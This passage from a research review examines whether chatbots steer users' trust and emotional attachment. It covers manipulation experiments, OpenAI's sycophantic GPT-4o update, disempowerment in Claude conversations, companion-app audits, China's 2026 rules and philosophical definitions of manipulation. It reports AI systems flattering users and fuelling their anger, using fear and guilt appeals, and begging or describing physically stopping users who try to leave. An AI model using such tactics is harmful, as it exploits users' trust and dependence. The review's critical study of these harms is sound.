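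Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* was far larger and put small amounts of money at stake. Its nine experiments had 10,101 participants in total, in the UK, the US and India. People gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that argued for one side. The model had two versions with the same hidden goal. One was instructed to use manipulative techniques, while the other was not and was explicitly told not to deceive people.

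After giving their final opinion, participants could commit money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of their bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the investment experiments, they could stake a further £1 on their chosen mix of funds, and in the health experiments, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants did not know this until the end.

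| Subject | Opinions | Agreeing to a first step, such as signing a petition | Committing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI versions had more effect than the cards | Both AI versions had more effect | No significant difference |
| Investment | Both AI versions had more effect | No significant difference | Both AI versions had more effect |
| Food supplements | Mixed results | No significant difference | No significant difference |

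The AI changed opinions more reliably than it changed what people did with their money, except for their decisions to invest. Participants who invested staked the money on their own final plan, so a conversation could have led more of them to invest by making them more confident in that plan, even if they did not trust the AI.

How often the model used manipulative techniques was a poor predictor of the outcome. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on policy. None of the eight techniques the researchers counted was flattery or a show of affection, so the count is little evidence about the methods most likely to build trust over time.

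This study also measured trust only alongside the choice, by asking participants about their general trust in AI after they had decided. Those who read the cards never talked to the model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the different things a conversation adds, such as more information and the chance to raise objections. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these results to users in general.

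### REA's small talk and the price of an apartment

Small talk by REA, the animated estate agent, raised some people's trust but had no significant effect on what they would pay for an apartment. This result may differ from those of the experiments in which AI advisers changed people's choices largely because only 18 people took part. If small talk had affected payment as strongly as the choice of partner affected compliance in Gressel and colleagues' study, an experiment of that size with equal groups would have detected the effect only about a quarter of the time.

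Unlike most of the later work, the REA experiment varied only the earlier conversation. Everyone saw the same apartment at the same markup over their stated budget. Cheng and colleagues' flattering and critical chatbots gave opposite verdicts, and Sabour and colleagues' agents recommended different options. These two experiments give strong evidence that advice influences people, but they can't isolate the effect of trusting the adviser.

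Like REA's small talk, the human and AI labels in Cheng and colleagues' experiment changed trust while the advice stayed the same. That experiment, which had 801 participants, also found no significant effect on people's judgements. The best-controlled comparisons therefore provide little support for the idea that liking or believing in an adviser makes its advice more effective. However, both involved a single encounter, and neither let people learn from experience whether the adviser was right.

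The evidence that trust changes what people do is somewhat better when the trust is based on performance. People who had watched Chen and colleagues' robot arm succeed with plastic bottles were less likely to step in when it reached for the wine glass. Jones and colleagues' participants followed an accurate assistant much more often than an inaccurate one once they could see the correct answers. In both cases people responded to evidence of ability, as they should if their trust is calibrated.

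How much a decision costs may also matter. Installing a free app takes a minute, and the sums in Google DeepMind's experiments were no more than a few pounds. REA asked people to consider paying 50% more than they had planned, possibly hundreds of dollars a month, though they were not actually renting the apartment. Rapport might sway a choice that costs almost nothing but have little effect on an expensive one. No participant in these experiments was asked to risk as much of their own money as the teacher's £8,000.

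## What deployed chatbots show

In most experiments so far, researchers decided which chatbot people used and roughly how long they used it. Outside a study, people pick their own chatbot and talk to it as much as they like. Company records cover millions of these users, including rare cases that an experiment with a thousand people would probably miss. But the records can't show how the same people would have felt or behaved without the chatbot.

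### How often signs of dependence appear

Alongside the randomised trial of ChatGPT by text and voice, Phang and colleagues analysed ordinary use of the service. They made about 36 million automated classifications of more than 3 million conversations. Each of their 25 classifiers used a language model to check a conversation for one kind of emotional cue. Five checked for broad cues, including signs of loneliness, compulsive or unhealthy use, and dependence on ChatGPT for emotional validation or support. The other 20 checked for narrower cues in the users' messages or ChatGPT's, such as whether ChatGPT used pet names, mirrored the user or asked personal questions.

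Most conversations contained no such cues, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues that did appear. The heaviest users were also more likely to report signs of dependence in the researchers' survey. A company that looked only at its average conversation would therefore see little sign of a problem.

These classifiers label text, which is only indirect evidence of a user's state. Emotional reliance includes distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and a single conversation rarely shows that. Someone who writes "I'd be lost without you" after ChatGPT fixes a spreadsheet may be joking. False positives also matter more when the state being counted is rare. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1% of conversations really show dependence, and that a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 90 correctly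 and 198 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which is at least 1.2 million people.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a different kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends because she is short of time.

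A language model rated each conversation for its potential to cause these three kinds of distortion. Severe ratings were most common for distorted beliefs, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

Some of these conversations show extreme reliance. In one group, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Users asked what to say, apparently sent the text with few or no changes, and came back for the next instruction. In another group, users addressed Claude as "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions about their routines, relationships and money.

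The best evidence of actual harm comes from users who returned to say they regretted what they had done. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later felt that the words were not theirs. Because these users judged their own actions afterward, the researchers did not have to guess what they valued. However, the logs include only people who told Claude about their regret, so they omit those who regretted a message in private and those who were glad they sent one.

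Vulnerability and similar risk factors were mostly associated with higher rates of potential and actual disempowerment. This makes them useful warning signs but does not show that they cause the harm. Automated ratings of the same conversations measured both the risk factors and the disempowerment, so a transcript that sounded troubled could have scored higher on both.

### Optimising for approval

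OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of what happened when it trained a model partly on users' approval. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind much of ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had decided the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

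OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

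The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive.

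An A/B test of this kind was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. If people tend to give agreement higher ratings, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and testing.

The episode fits the prediction that training on approval produces sycophancy, and it happened in a commercial product. It doesn't show which change caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI made several at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It is also weak evidence about steering people's attitudes over time, because the update lasted only a few days and OpenAI did not report whether users trusted ChatGPT more or followed its advice more often.

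Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in Claude's feedback data. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up ratings more often than the average conversation. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which reply people would prefer and supplies the reward during training. Although Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Training on short-term approval could therefore encourage conduct that users later regret. Another explanation for the high ratings is that some people want to hand over decisions and like a chatbot that lets them.

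The share of flagged conversations in the feedback data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to those models. Different people may have started to leave ratings, or users may have come to trust AI and confide in it more. Researchers cannot tell from logs alone whether the rise came from a change in the chatbot or in its users.

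In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it also strengthens the incentive for a system to change what satisfies its users, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob. Long-term satisfaction would be a safer target if OpenAI also measured things outside the conversation, such as whether people later regretted the advice.

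Users' reactions to losing GPT-4o give some indication of how attached they had become. In August 2025 OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some in the terms people use for losing a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) says that Replika users had earlier reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed erotic role-play from its app.

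Withdrawing a model is one of the few events that reveal this kind of distress. But public complaints come from the people who care most, so we can't use them to estimate how common the distress was. Some users also missed GPT-4o because their work depended on it. The protesters wanted back a version that OpenAI had kept after the April rollback, so the few days of extreme flattery cannot explain their attachment.

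### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues mainly studied a much smaller kind of parting, when a user tries to end a conversation. They first checked whether users say goodbye to a chatbot at all, rather than just closing the window. In three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later" ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and in some of the longest the rate passed 50%. An app can therefore tell from a goodbye that the user is about to leave, and the most engaged users say goodbye most often.

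The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or claimed that the companion would suffer. The rates varied widely:

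| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one that sold no premium extras. Its result fits the idea that commercial incentives produce these replies, but one app is too few to establish it. Several of the others let people create their own characters, so a clingy reply may come from a character's script or from fiction in the model's training data. The audit doesn't establish whether the apps' makers intended these replies.

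It also counts some fairly mild remarks. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might say without meaning to manipulate. At the other extreme, some companions described physically stopping the user from leaving.

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 people in the United States to test whether such replies work. Each person talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a second experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the replies and said how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The neutral reply was slightly less warm than in the first experiment.

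| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

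All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat significantly longer than the neutral one. The most effective reply kept them for an extra 82 seconds on average. The paper describes the effect as an increase of up to 14 times, but that ratio is large because people who received the neutral farewell sent almost no further messages.

Part of the effect may come from ordinary turn-taking, since a chatbot that says it has one more thing to tell the user invites a reply in a way that "Goodbye and take care" does not. A harmless question, such as whether the user would like a summary of the conversation, might also have kept people longer. The experiment did not test such a question, so it can't show how much of the effect depended on emotional pressure.

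Participants also rated their curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear the one more thing. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not how long they stayed, which suggests short bursts of protest. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

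This analysis is less secure than the main result. De Freitas and colleagues randomised Jessie's reply but not the emotions, which people rated only after they had finished talking. Someone who had stayed for five minutes may have concluded that they must have been curious.

Politeness also seems to have kept some people writing. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had continued after a manipulative reply. In about 43% of them, the person responded politely, sometimes reassuring Jessie or offering to come back later. About three-quarters of these people said again that they wanted to leave, but a company would still record the extra time as engagement.

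In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the one-more-thing reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. It raised curiosity but left enjoyment unchanged. So at least one effective way to keep people in a conversation does not require building trust or affection first. Fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of guilt, though, because guilt may need a longer relationship. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas has since argued that companions present themselves as needing care as well as giving it, which can make users feel responsible for them.

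The one-more-thing reply, which appeals to curiosity, was the most effective and among the least risky for a company. People recognised all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Begging and physical restraint also made them more likely to want to leave the app, criticise it or see it sued, but the one-more-thing reply did not. A company that tested different replies and kept those that increased time spent without increasing complaints could therefore end up using the one-more-thing reply, even if nobody there intended to manipulate users.

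### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

Longer conversations aren't necessarily harmful, so it matters whether people become worse off over months of use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. This panel study questioned the same people repeatedly, so researchers can check whether changes in chatbot use come before or after changes in loneliness.

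When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they tended to feel lonelier afterwards, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Greater chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who scored lower on that measure later used chatbots more.

The study offers initial evidence of a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier, but neither measure showed both halves of it. A single question is also more easily affected by a passing mood or by how someone reads the wording. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

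Knowing which change came first rules out some explanations, but something else could still have caused both changes. A failing marriage, for example, could lead a woman to start talking to a chatbot in the spring and leave her isolated by the autumn.

The panel doesn't necessarily conflict with Kirk and colleagues' null result on wellbeing, because the panel covered a year of whatever use people chose, while the trial covered a month of brief conversations. The panel could show a harm that the trial missed because it builds slowly or affects only people who talk for hours, but it could also show a misleading correlation.

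### Signs of attachment anxiety in ordinary messages

Some users may be more susceptible than others. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for one possible sign of this by measuring attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance in 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and asking about their experiences with the chatbot. Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance in close relationships, and attachment avoidance is discomfort with closeness.

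More anxious people reported more trust in ChatGPT's information, and more avoidant people reported less. Each standard deviation of anxiety was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more trust, and each standard deviation of avoidance with 0.15 standard deviations less. Anxious people were also more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT and more likely to say it had changed how they wrote or learned, but they were not significantly more worried about relying on it too much.

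The study measured trust with a single question about accuracy and did not test whether anxious users were more likely to follow bad advice. The result is still relevant to calibration, because fear of abandonment is not evidence of ChatGPT's accuracy. If that fear raises a user's trust, some of her trust is unrelated to the chatbot's reliability. But the correlation could have other causes, for instance that anxious people ask for more help with things ChatGPT does well.

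Wang and colleagues then analysed 19,930 short messages from participants who had shared their chat histories. More anxious users wrote more about emotion (a correlation of 0.31) and the future (0.28), and used more words such as "I" and "my" (0.28). But in a sample of messages from the most anxious users, 59% asked for technical or homework help and only 13% were personal self-expression. The teacher's request for a lesson plan might therefore reveal something about her even if she didn't mention her father.

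These correlations are too weak to diagnose anyone. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that someone who uses more emotional words than the typical user has about a 60% chance of also being more anxious than typical, compared with 50% by chance. A system could do better by combining many signs over months of conversation, but Wang and colleagues did not test one on individuals. They do cite evidence that language models can infer psychological traits from short samples of text.

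A weak signal can also be useful to a system with millions of users, because it doesn't need to be right about each one. A company might use it to show anxious users more reminders to check important answers. Wang and colleagues warn that a company might also charge for continued conversation when a user seems to need reassurance. They recommend that regulators consider banning the commercial use of such profiles, or at least require companies to disclose them.

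### China's rules on emotional dependence

In April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued binding rules on human-like interactive services, which came into force on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companion apps. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants and education unless these also involve such interaction.

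The agencies changed an important requirement before the rules took effect. The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), explicitly required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) described. This explicit requirement does not appear in the final rules, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates in full into Japanese.

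| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Rules in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing users | Assess emotions and degree of dependence, while protecting privacy | No explicit duty to assess either, but providers must promptly identify risks to users' safety and be able to warn of excessive dependence |
| Signs of dependence | Intervene as necessary, and remind the user that the content comes from AI | Remind the user prominently that the content comes from AI |
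| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to take a break | Remind the user to watch the time, every two hours |
| Leaving | Companionship services must not obstruct the user | All covered services must stop promptly when asked, and must not obstruct the user by prolonging the conversation |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent needed for any user interaction data | Separate consent needed only for interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information |

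The text therefore no longer contains a general duty to assess every user's emotions and dependence, but several of the remaining duties are hard to meet without some assessment. A provider that discovers extreme emotional swings must respond with calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If it discovers a clear threat to someone's life, or a serious financial loss, it must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must also act when it discovers signs of excessive dependence. A provider that never looked for these problems would discover none, but it would struggle to show that it could warn of dependence or identify risks promptly. Xinhua (2026) described the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

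The rules allow less intrusive methods in some cases. The two-hour reminder requires only a timer. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the steps for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to everyone. A provider could also watch for long hours of use and explicit statements of distress without building a detailed psychological profile, though this would miss users who became dependent through short daily conversations.

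Other articles address much of the conduct in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. The ban on prolonging a conversation after a user asks to leave seems to cover a companion that begs the user to stay or brings up one more thing, although regulators may have to decide whether "I'm heading off now" counts as asking to leave. The rules also prohibit excessive flattery that creates emotional dependence and damages users' real relationships, and psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their interests. They bar providers from making users' dependence or psychological control a goal of the service.

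The fines are small for a large company. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which would matter much more.

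A provider could use an estimate of a user's dependence to protect or exploit them. If a companion app estimates that a widower has become dependent, it could remind him that he is talking to a machine. It could also use the estimate to identify him as someone who will stay when the companion says it will miss him. The rules prohibit the second use if it deepens his dependence and harms his relationships, but no article specifically requires the provider to keep the estimate from the system that writes the replies.

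A provider could reduce the risk by having a separate program make the estimate and trigger reminders, without sharing the estimate with the chatbot or the team that tries to increase the time users spend. Auditors could then check where the estimate went. But this would not stop a chatbot trained on user approval from making its own estimate. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model learned to tell vulnerable users from others through conversation alone.

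## Does steering these states count as manipulation?

Whether a chatbot that steers trust or attachment is manipulating people depends on the definition of manipulation, which researchers have not agreed on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers some neutral and beneficial persuasion alongside harmful manipulation because the two are hard to separate.

### Why it might be manipulation

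The teacher can't check most of the chatbot's advice, so she judges it by whatever cues she has, just as a buyer who can't test silver relies on the hallmark. A forger who stamps the hallmark on tin exploits the buyer's need to rely on it, even if the buyer is careful.

Warmth is a cue of this sort. Among people it is fair evidence of goodwill, because someone who remembers that your father went into hospital on Tuesday has usually made an effort. But a developer can make a chatbot warmer without improving its advice, and the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm gave worse answers. If that warmth raises the teacher's trust, the developer has benefited from a mental shortcut that the teacher can't do without.

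El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call a chatbot's output manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to make their decision-making worse. They expect flattery, mirroring, agreement and talk of a relationship, among other features, to build trust and rapport. They think building rapport always carries some risk, because it makes a system without feelings seem to have them.

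### Why it might not be

Believing a trusted source is usually sensible. A patient can reasonably take a pill because her doctor recommends it, without weighing the clinical trials herself. People also build trust in ways that don't involve evidence. Doctors put patients at ease, teachers joke with their classes, and friends are kind before they give advice. These are ordinary parts of good teaching, care and friendship, so raising trust by something other than evidence isn't manipulation in itself.

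Rapport can also help people reason. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that people listen more readily to sound arguments from someone they trust. Gabriel and colleagues describe an AI tutor whose friendly manner makes pupils more willing to work on calculus with it, without misleading them about what it can do or whose interests it serves.

The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks, though. Gabriel and colleagues point out that doctors largely share their patients' goals, and that long-standing professional standards limit how they may use patients' trust. An AI developer may have commercial aims that the user doesn't share. Social roles also matter. Shoppers expect a salesperson to be charming and allow for it, but the teacher may not do the same for a chatbot that has spent five weeks acting as a confidant.

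Both sides appeal to the fact that trust saves people from reasoning everything out, so that fact can't settle the question. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, shows why with two counterexamples to the common view that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, in the sense of conscious deliberation. Testimony from a source people find credible often bypasses reason, since they tend to accept it at face value, but it isn't manipulation. Charm, by contrast, can be manipulative without bypassing reason.

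The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, lists charm first among ten everyday tactics that people might call manipulative. In its example, Irving charms Tonya into wanting to please him by doing what he asks. She does it because she knows it will please him, and she may think the matter through quite carefully first.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason includes some influence that isn't manipulative and misses some that is. For trust, a better question is whether someone has led users to misplace it. Calibration measures this by comparing how much users trust a system with how reliable it is.

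### A calibration test

The test that follows is this report's own construction. Suppose that a chatbot's advice on some kind of question is right 70% of the time. Following it gains the user 10 points when it is right and loses her 30 when it is wrong, and ignoring it gains and loses nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the advice is right, following it is worth on average

$$10p - 30(1-p) = 40p - 30$$

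The expected gain is positive only when $p$ is above 75%. A user who correctly puts the chance at 70% will decline. If the chatbot's warmth raises her estimate to 90%, she will accept because she expects to gain 6 points, but she will lose 2 on average.

Now suppose another chatbot really is right 90% of the time on such questions, and its user reaches the same estimate by checking its past answers. She also accepts, expecting to gain 6, and on average she does.

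| Situation | User's estimate | Real reliability | Choice | Expected gain | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 70% | 70% | Declines | 0 | 0 |
| Warm chatbot | 90% | 70% | Accepts | +6 | −2 |
| Chatbot with a good record | 90% | 90% | Accepts | +6 | +6 |

The two users who accept are equally trusting and would give the same answers on a trust questionnaire. The difference is in how their estimates compare with the facts and what produced those estimates. A system's conduct therefore fails the test when both of these are true:

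1. It moves the user's estimate further from the real reliability of the advice.
2. It would have moved her estimate just as much if the reliability had been different.

The second condition is needed because users can come to trust a chatbot too much by chance. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time, about 15% of users who check ten of its answers will find at least nine correct. These users will overrate it, though nobody has manipulated them. Among users who check 20 answers, only about 3.5% will find at least 18 correct. Checking more answers therefore tends to correct the error, whereas more warmth from the chatbot does not.

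The same condition shows when warmth would be fair evidence. Suppose half of all chatbots are right 90% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time. If a user knows nothing about her chatbot, 70% is a sensible estimate of how often it is right. To raise that estimate to 75%, she would have to be 62.5% sure that it was one of the better ones. Warmth would justify that much confidence only if the better chatbots were at least 1.67 times as likely to be warm as the worse ones. It would justify an estimate of 90% only if none of the worse ones were warm. If warmth is equally common in both groups, her estimate should stay at 70%.

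Inflated trust does not always change a choice. If a wrong answer lost the user 10 points instead of 30, following the advice would gain her points on average as long as the chatbot was right more than 50% of the time, so she would accept at either estimate. But she takes her inflated estimate into later decisions, and she will accept advice she should reject whenever the break-even point lies between 70% and 90%. If break-even points were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that would be one decision in five. With 40 points at stake each time, she would lose an average of 0.8 points per decision. Halving the error would cut that loss to a quarter. She would lose the same 0.8 points if she underestimated the chatbot by 20 percentage points, so a developer that made a good adviser needlessly cold would also harm users.

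The 70% has to cover more than competence. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish trust in an assistant's abilities from trust that the assistant and its developer are on the user's side. In one of their examples, an assistant seems to book holidays to suit the user but favours airlines and hotels that have paid for preferential treatment. Its advice is less likely to be right for the user, even though it may know a great deal about flights.

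Researchers could apply this test in the randomised trial of warm and plain chatbots suggested earlier. They would ask participants how likely the advice is to be right, or offer them bets at different odds and see which they take. They would also need to know how accurate the advice is, so the method only works for questions with answers that someone can check. It would work for tax and much of medicine, but not for questions like whether to leave a husband, because nobody can say how often a chatbot gets those right.

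### Hard cases for the test

Suppose a user thinks an AI's advice is right 60% of the time, when it is right 90% of the time. She declines the advice and misses an average gain of 6 points. If the AI's warm manner raises her estimate to 90%, she accepts it. Her estimate is now correct, so the warmth passes the test, but it would have worked equally well for a bad adviser.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Massimo Renzo the view that manipulation includes deliberately getting someone to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Many philosophers also think that manipulation always counts against an action but doesn't always make it wrong overall. A nurse who charms a frightened patient into taking the right medicine may have done the right thing, but it would have been better if an explanation had worked. A chatbot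 can often offer an explanation, for example by showing a user who doubts it its record.

**Good answers about something else.** The chatbot gets the teacher's tax form right, which raises her confidence in its investment advice from 70% to 90%. If skill at tax tells her little about skill at investments, the tax answers fail the test. Yet a chatbot that only answered her questions has done nothing wrong. The same can't be said of a planner that waited to mention the fund until the tax answers had raised her confidence, even though the teacher sees exactly the same messages. The test can therefore detect distorted trust, but deciding whether the system is to blame also requires knowing why it acted as it did.

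Chen and colleagues' simulated robot, which usually broke the wine glass, dropped bottles on purpose so that people would take over. This makes people's estimate of how well it handles the glass more accurate. The drops also carry real information, because the robot stages them only when it expects to break the glass. So the tactic doesn't count as manipulation where the glass is concerned, but it does for the bottles, because people would wrongly conclude that the robot is clumsy with them.

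Deception that happened to help would therefore pass a test applied only to the immediate decision. If the test covers everything the person comes to believe about the robot, it also detects the error about the bottles. Even then it measures only the size of the error, and someone who objects to being fooled may not care that the error was small.

The test misses charm that doesn't change the user's estimate. Suppose the teacher still thinks the fund is only 70% likely to suit her, but after five weeks of kindness she would feel bad about turning the chatbot down. If avoiding that feeling is worth 3 points to her, accepting is worth −2 + 3, or +1. She therefore accepts and loses 2 points on the investment, even though her estimate is perfectly calibrated.

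A recent theory by the philosopher Robert Noggle might cover her case. He argues that manipulation works by causing a mistake, which can be either a faulty belief or an act against one's own better judgement. If the teacher thinks she ought to refuse and gives in anyway, she has made the second kind of mistake. If she sincerely thinks the chatbot's approval is worth the money, she hasn't, and the remaining question is how she came to value its approval so much.

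### Baselines for liking and emotional reliance

No amount of fondness for a chatbot is correct in the way an estimate of its accuracy can be. But fondness can come with false beliefs. Gabriel and colleagues warn that a companion's emotional language may lead people to feel responsible for its well-being, and guilty when they can't meet needs it doesn't have. Correcting such beliefs may not end the attachment, because people also form bonds with systems they know to be machines, so we need a standard other than the truth of the user's beliefs to judge the attachment itself.

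Informed consent is the most familiar candidate for what separates acceptable steering from manipulation. A widower who downloads a companion app might be told clearly that it will try to make him attached to it, and consent to that. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) think people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

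But manipulation is hard to define in terms of consent. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, list four parts of an informed decision: the person understands the matter, has accurate information, understands the AI's influence, and is not being manipulated. The last part means we would have to know what manipulation is before we could tell whether the consent was informed.

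Timing also makes consent difficult to judge. Before the widower installs the app, he doesn't know what it is like to depend on it. Six months later he knows, but his decision to consent may come from that dependence. The European Parliament's June 2023 amendments to the draft EU AI Act would have allowed subliminal techniques in approved therapy if patients gave specific informed consent. Franklin and colleagues urged caution about this exemption because the EU's medicines regulator did not regulate digital therapies.

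The test of reflective endorsement is whether the person approves of the change after thinking it over. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This test has the advantage of using the person's own standards.

It can go wrong when the influence produces its own approval, as it did with Bob. Klenk raises a more awkward possibility, that an AI system might change people's views about what counts as manipulation. Requiring approval both before and after the influence would prevent much of this, but it would also rule out some good surprises, such as when the app draws a reluctant widower out of the house and he is later grateful. Companies would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be asking people whether they wanted to use the product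 less.

A third possibility is the gap between liking and wanting, which Kirk and colleagues used as a sign of dependence. Researchers can follow it over time, and it doesn't require the widower to understand his own situation. But it would miss the problem if someone enjoyed every conversation with a companion while losing touch with all his friends. It could also wrongly flag a person who keeps going to a bereavement group that she finds painful and worthwhile. And it doesn't identify a cause, because loneliness alone could produce the same gap.

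Of the three, reflective endorsement seems the best starting point, provided that someone asks the user both before and after the change and also checks a few facts outside the conversation, such as how often the widower sees other people. This standard is weaker than the one for trust because it can show that a change was unwelcome but can't measure how far it went wrong.

### What rival accounts say about the same cases

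Other definitions place the fault somewhere else, and they give different verdicts.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. "Covertly" means the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it.

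Carroll, Chan and colleagues do not settle on one definition, but offer four things to look for:

- **Incentive:** whether influencing people raises the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system behaves as though it were reasoning or planning about how that influence serves its objective.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of what the system is trying to change in them.
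- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves people worse off than some alternative.

They also criticise the definition behind Mirror's Manipulation Score, because it can count beneficial changes in preference as manipulation.

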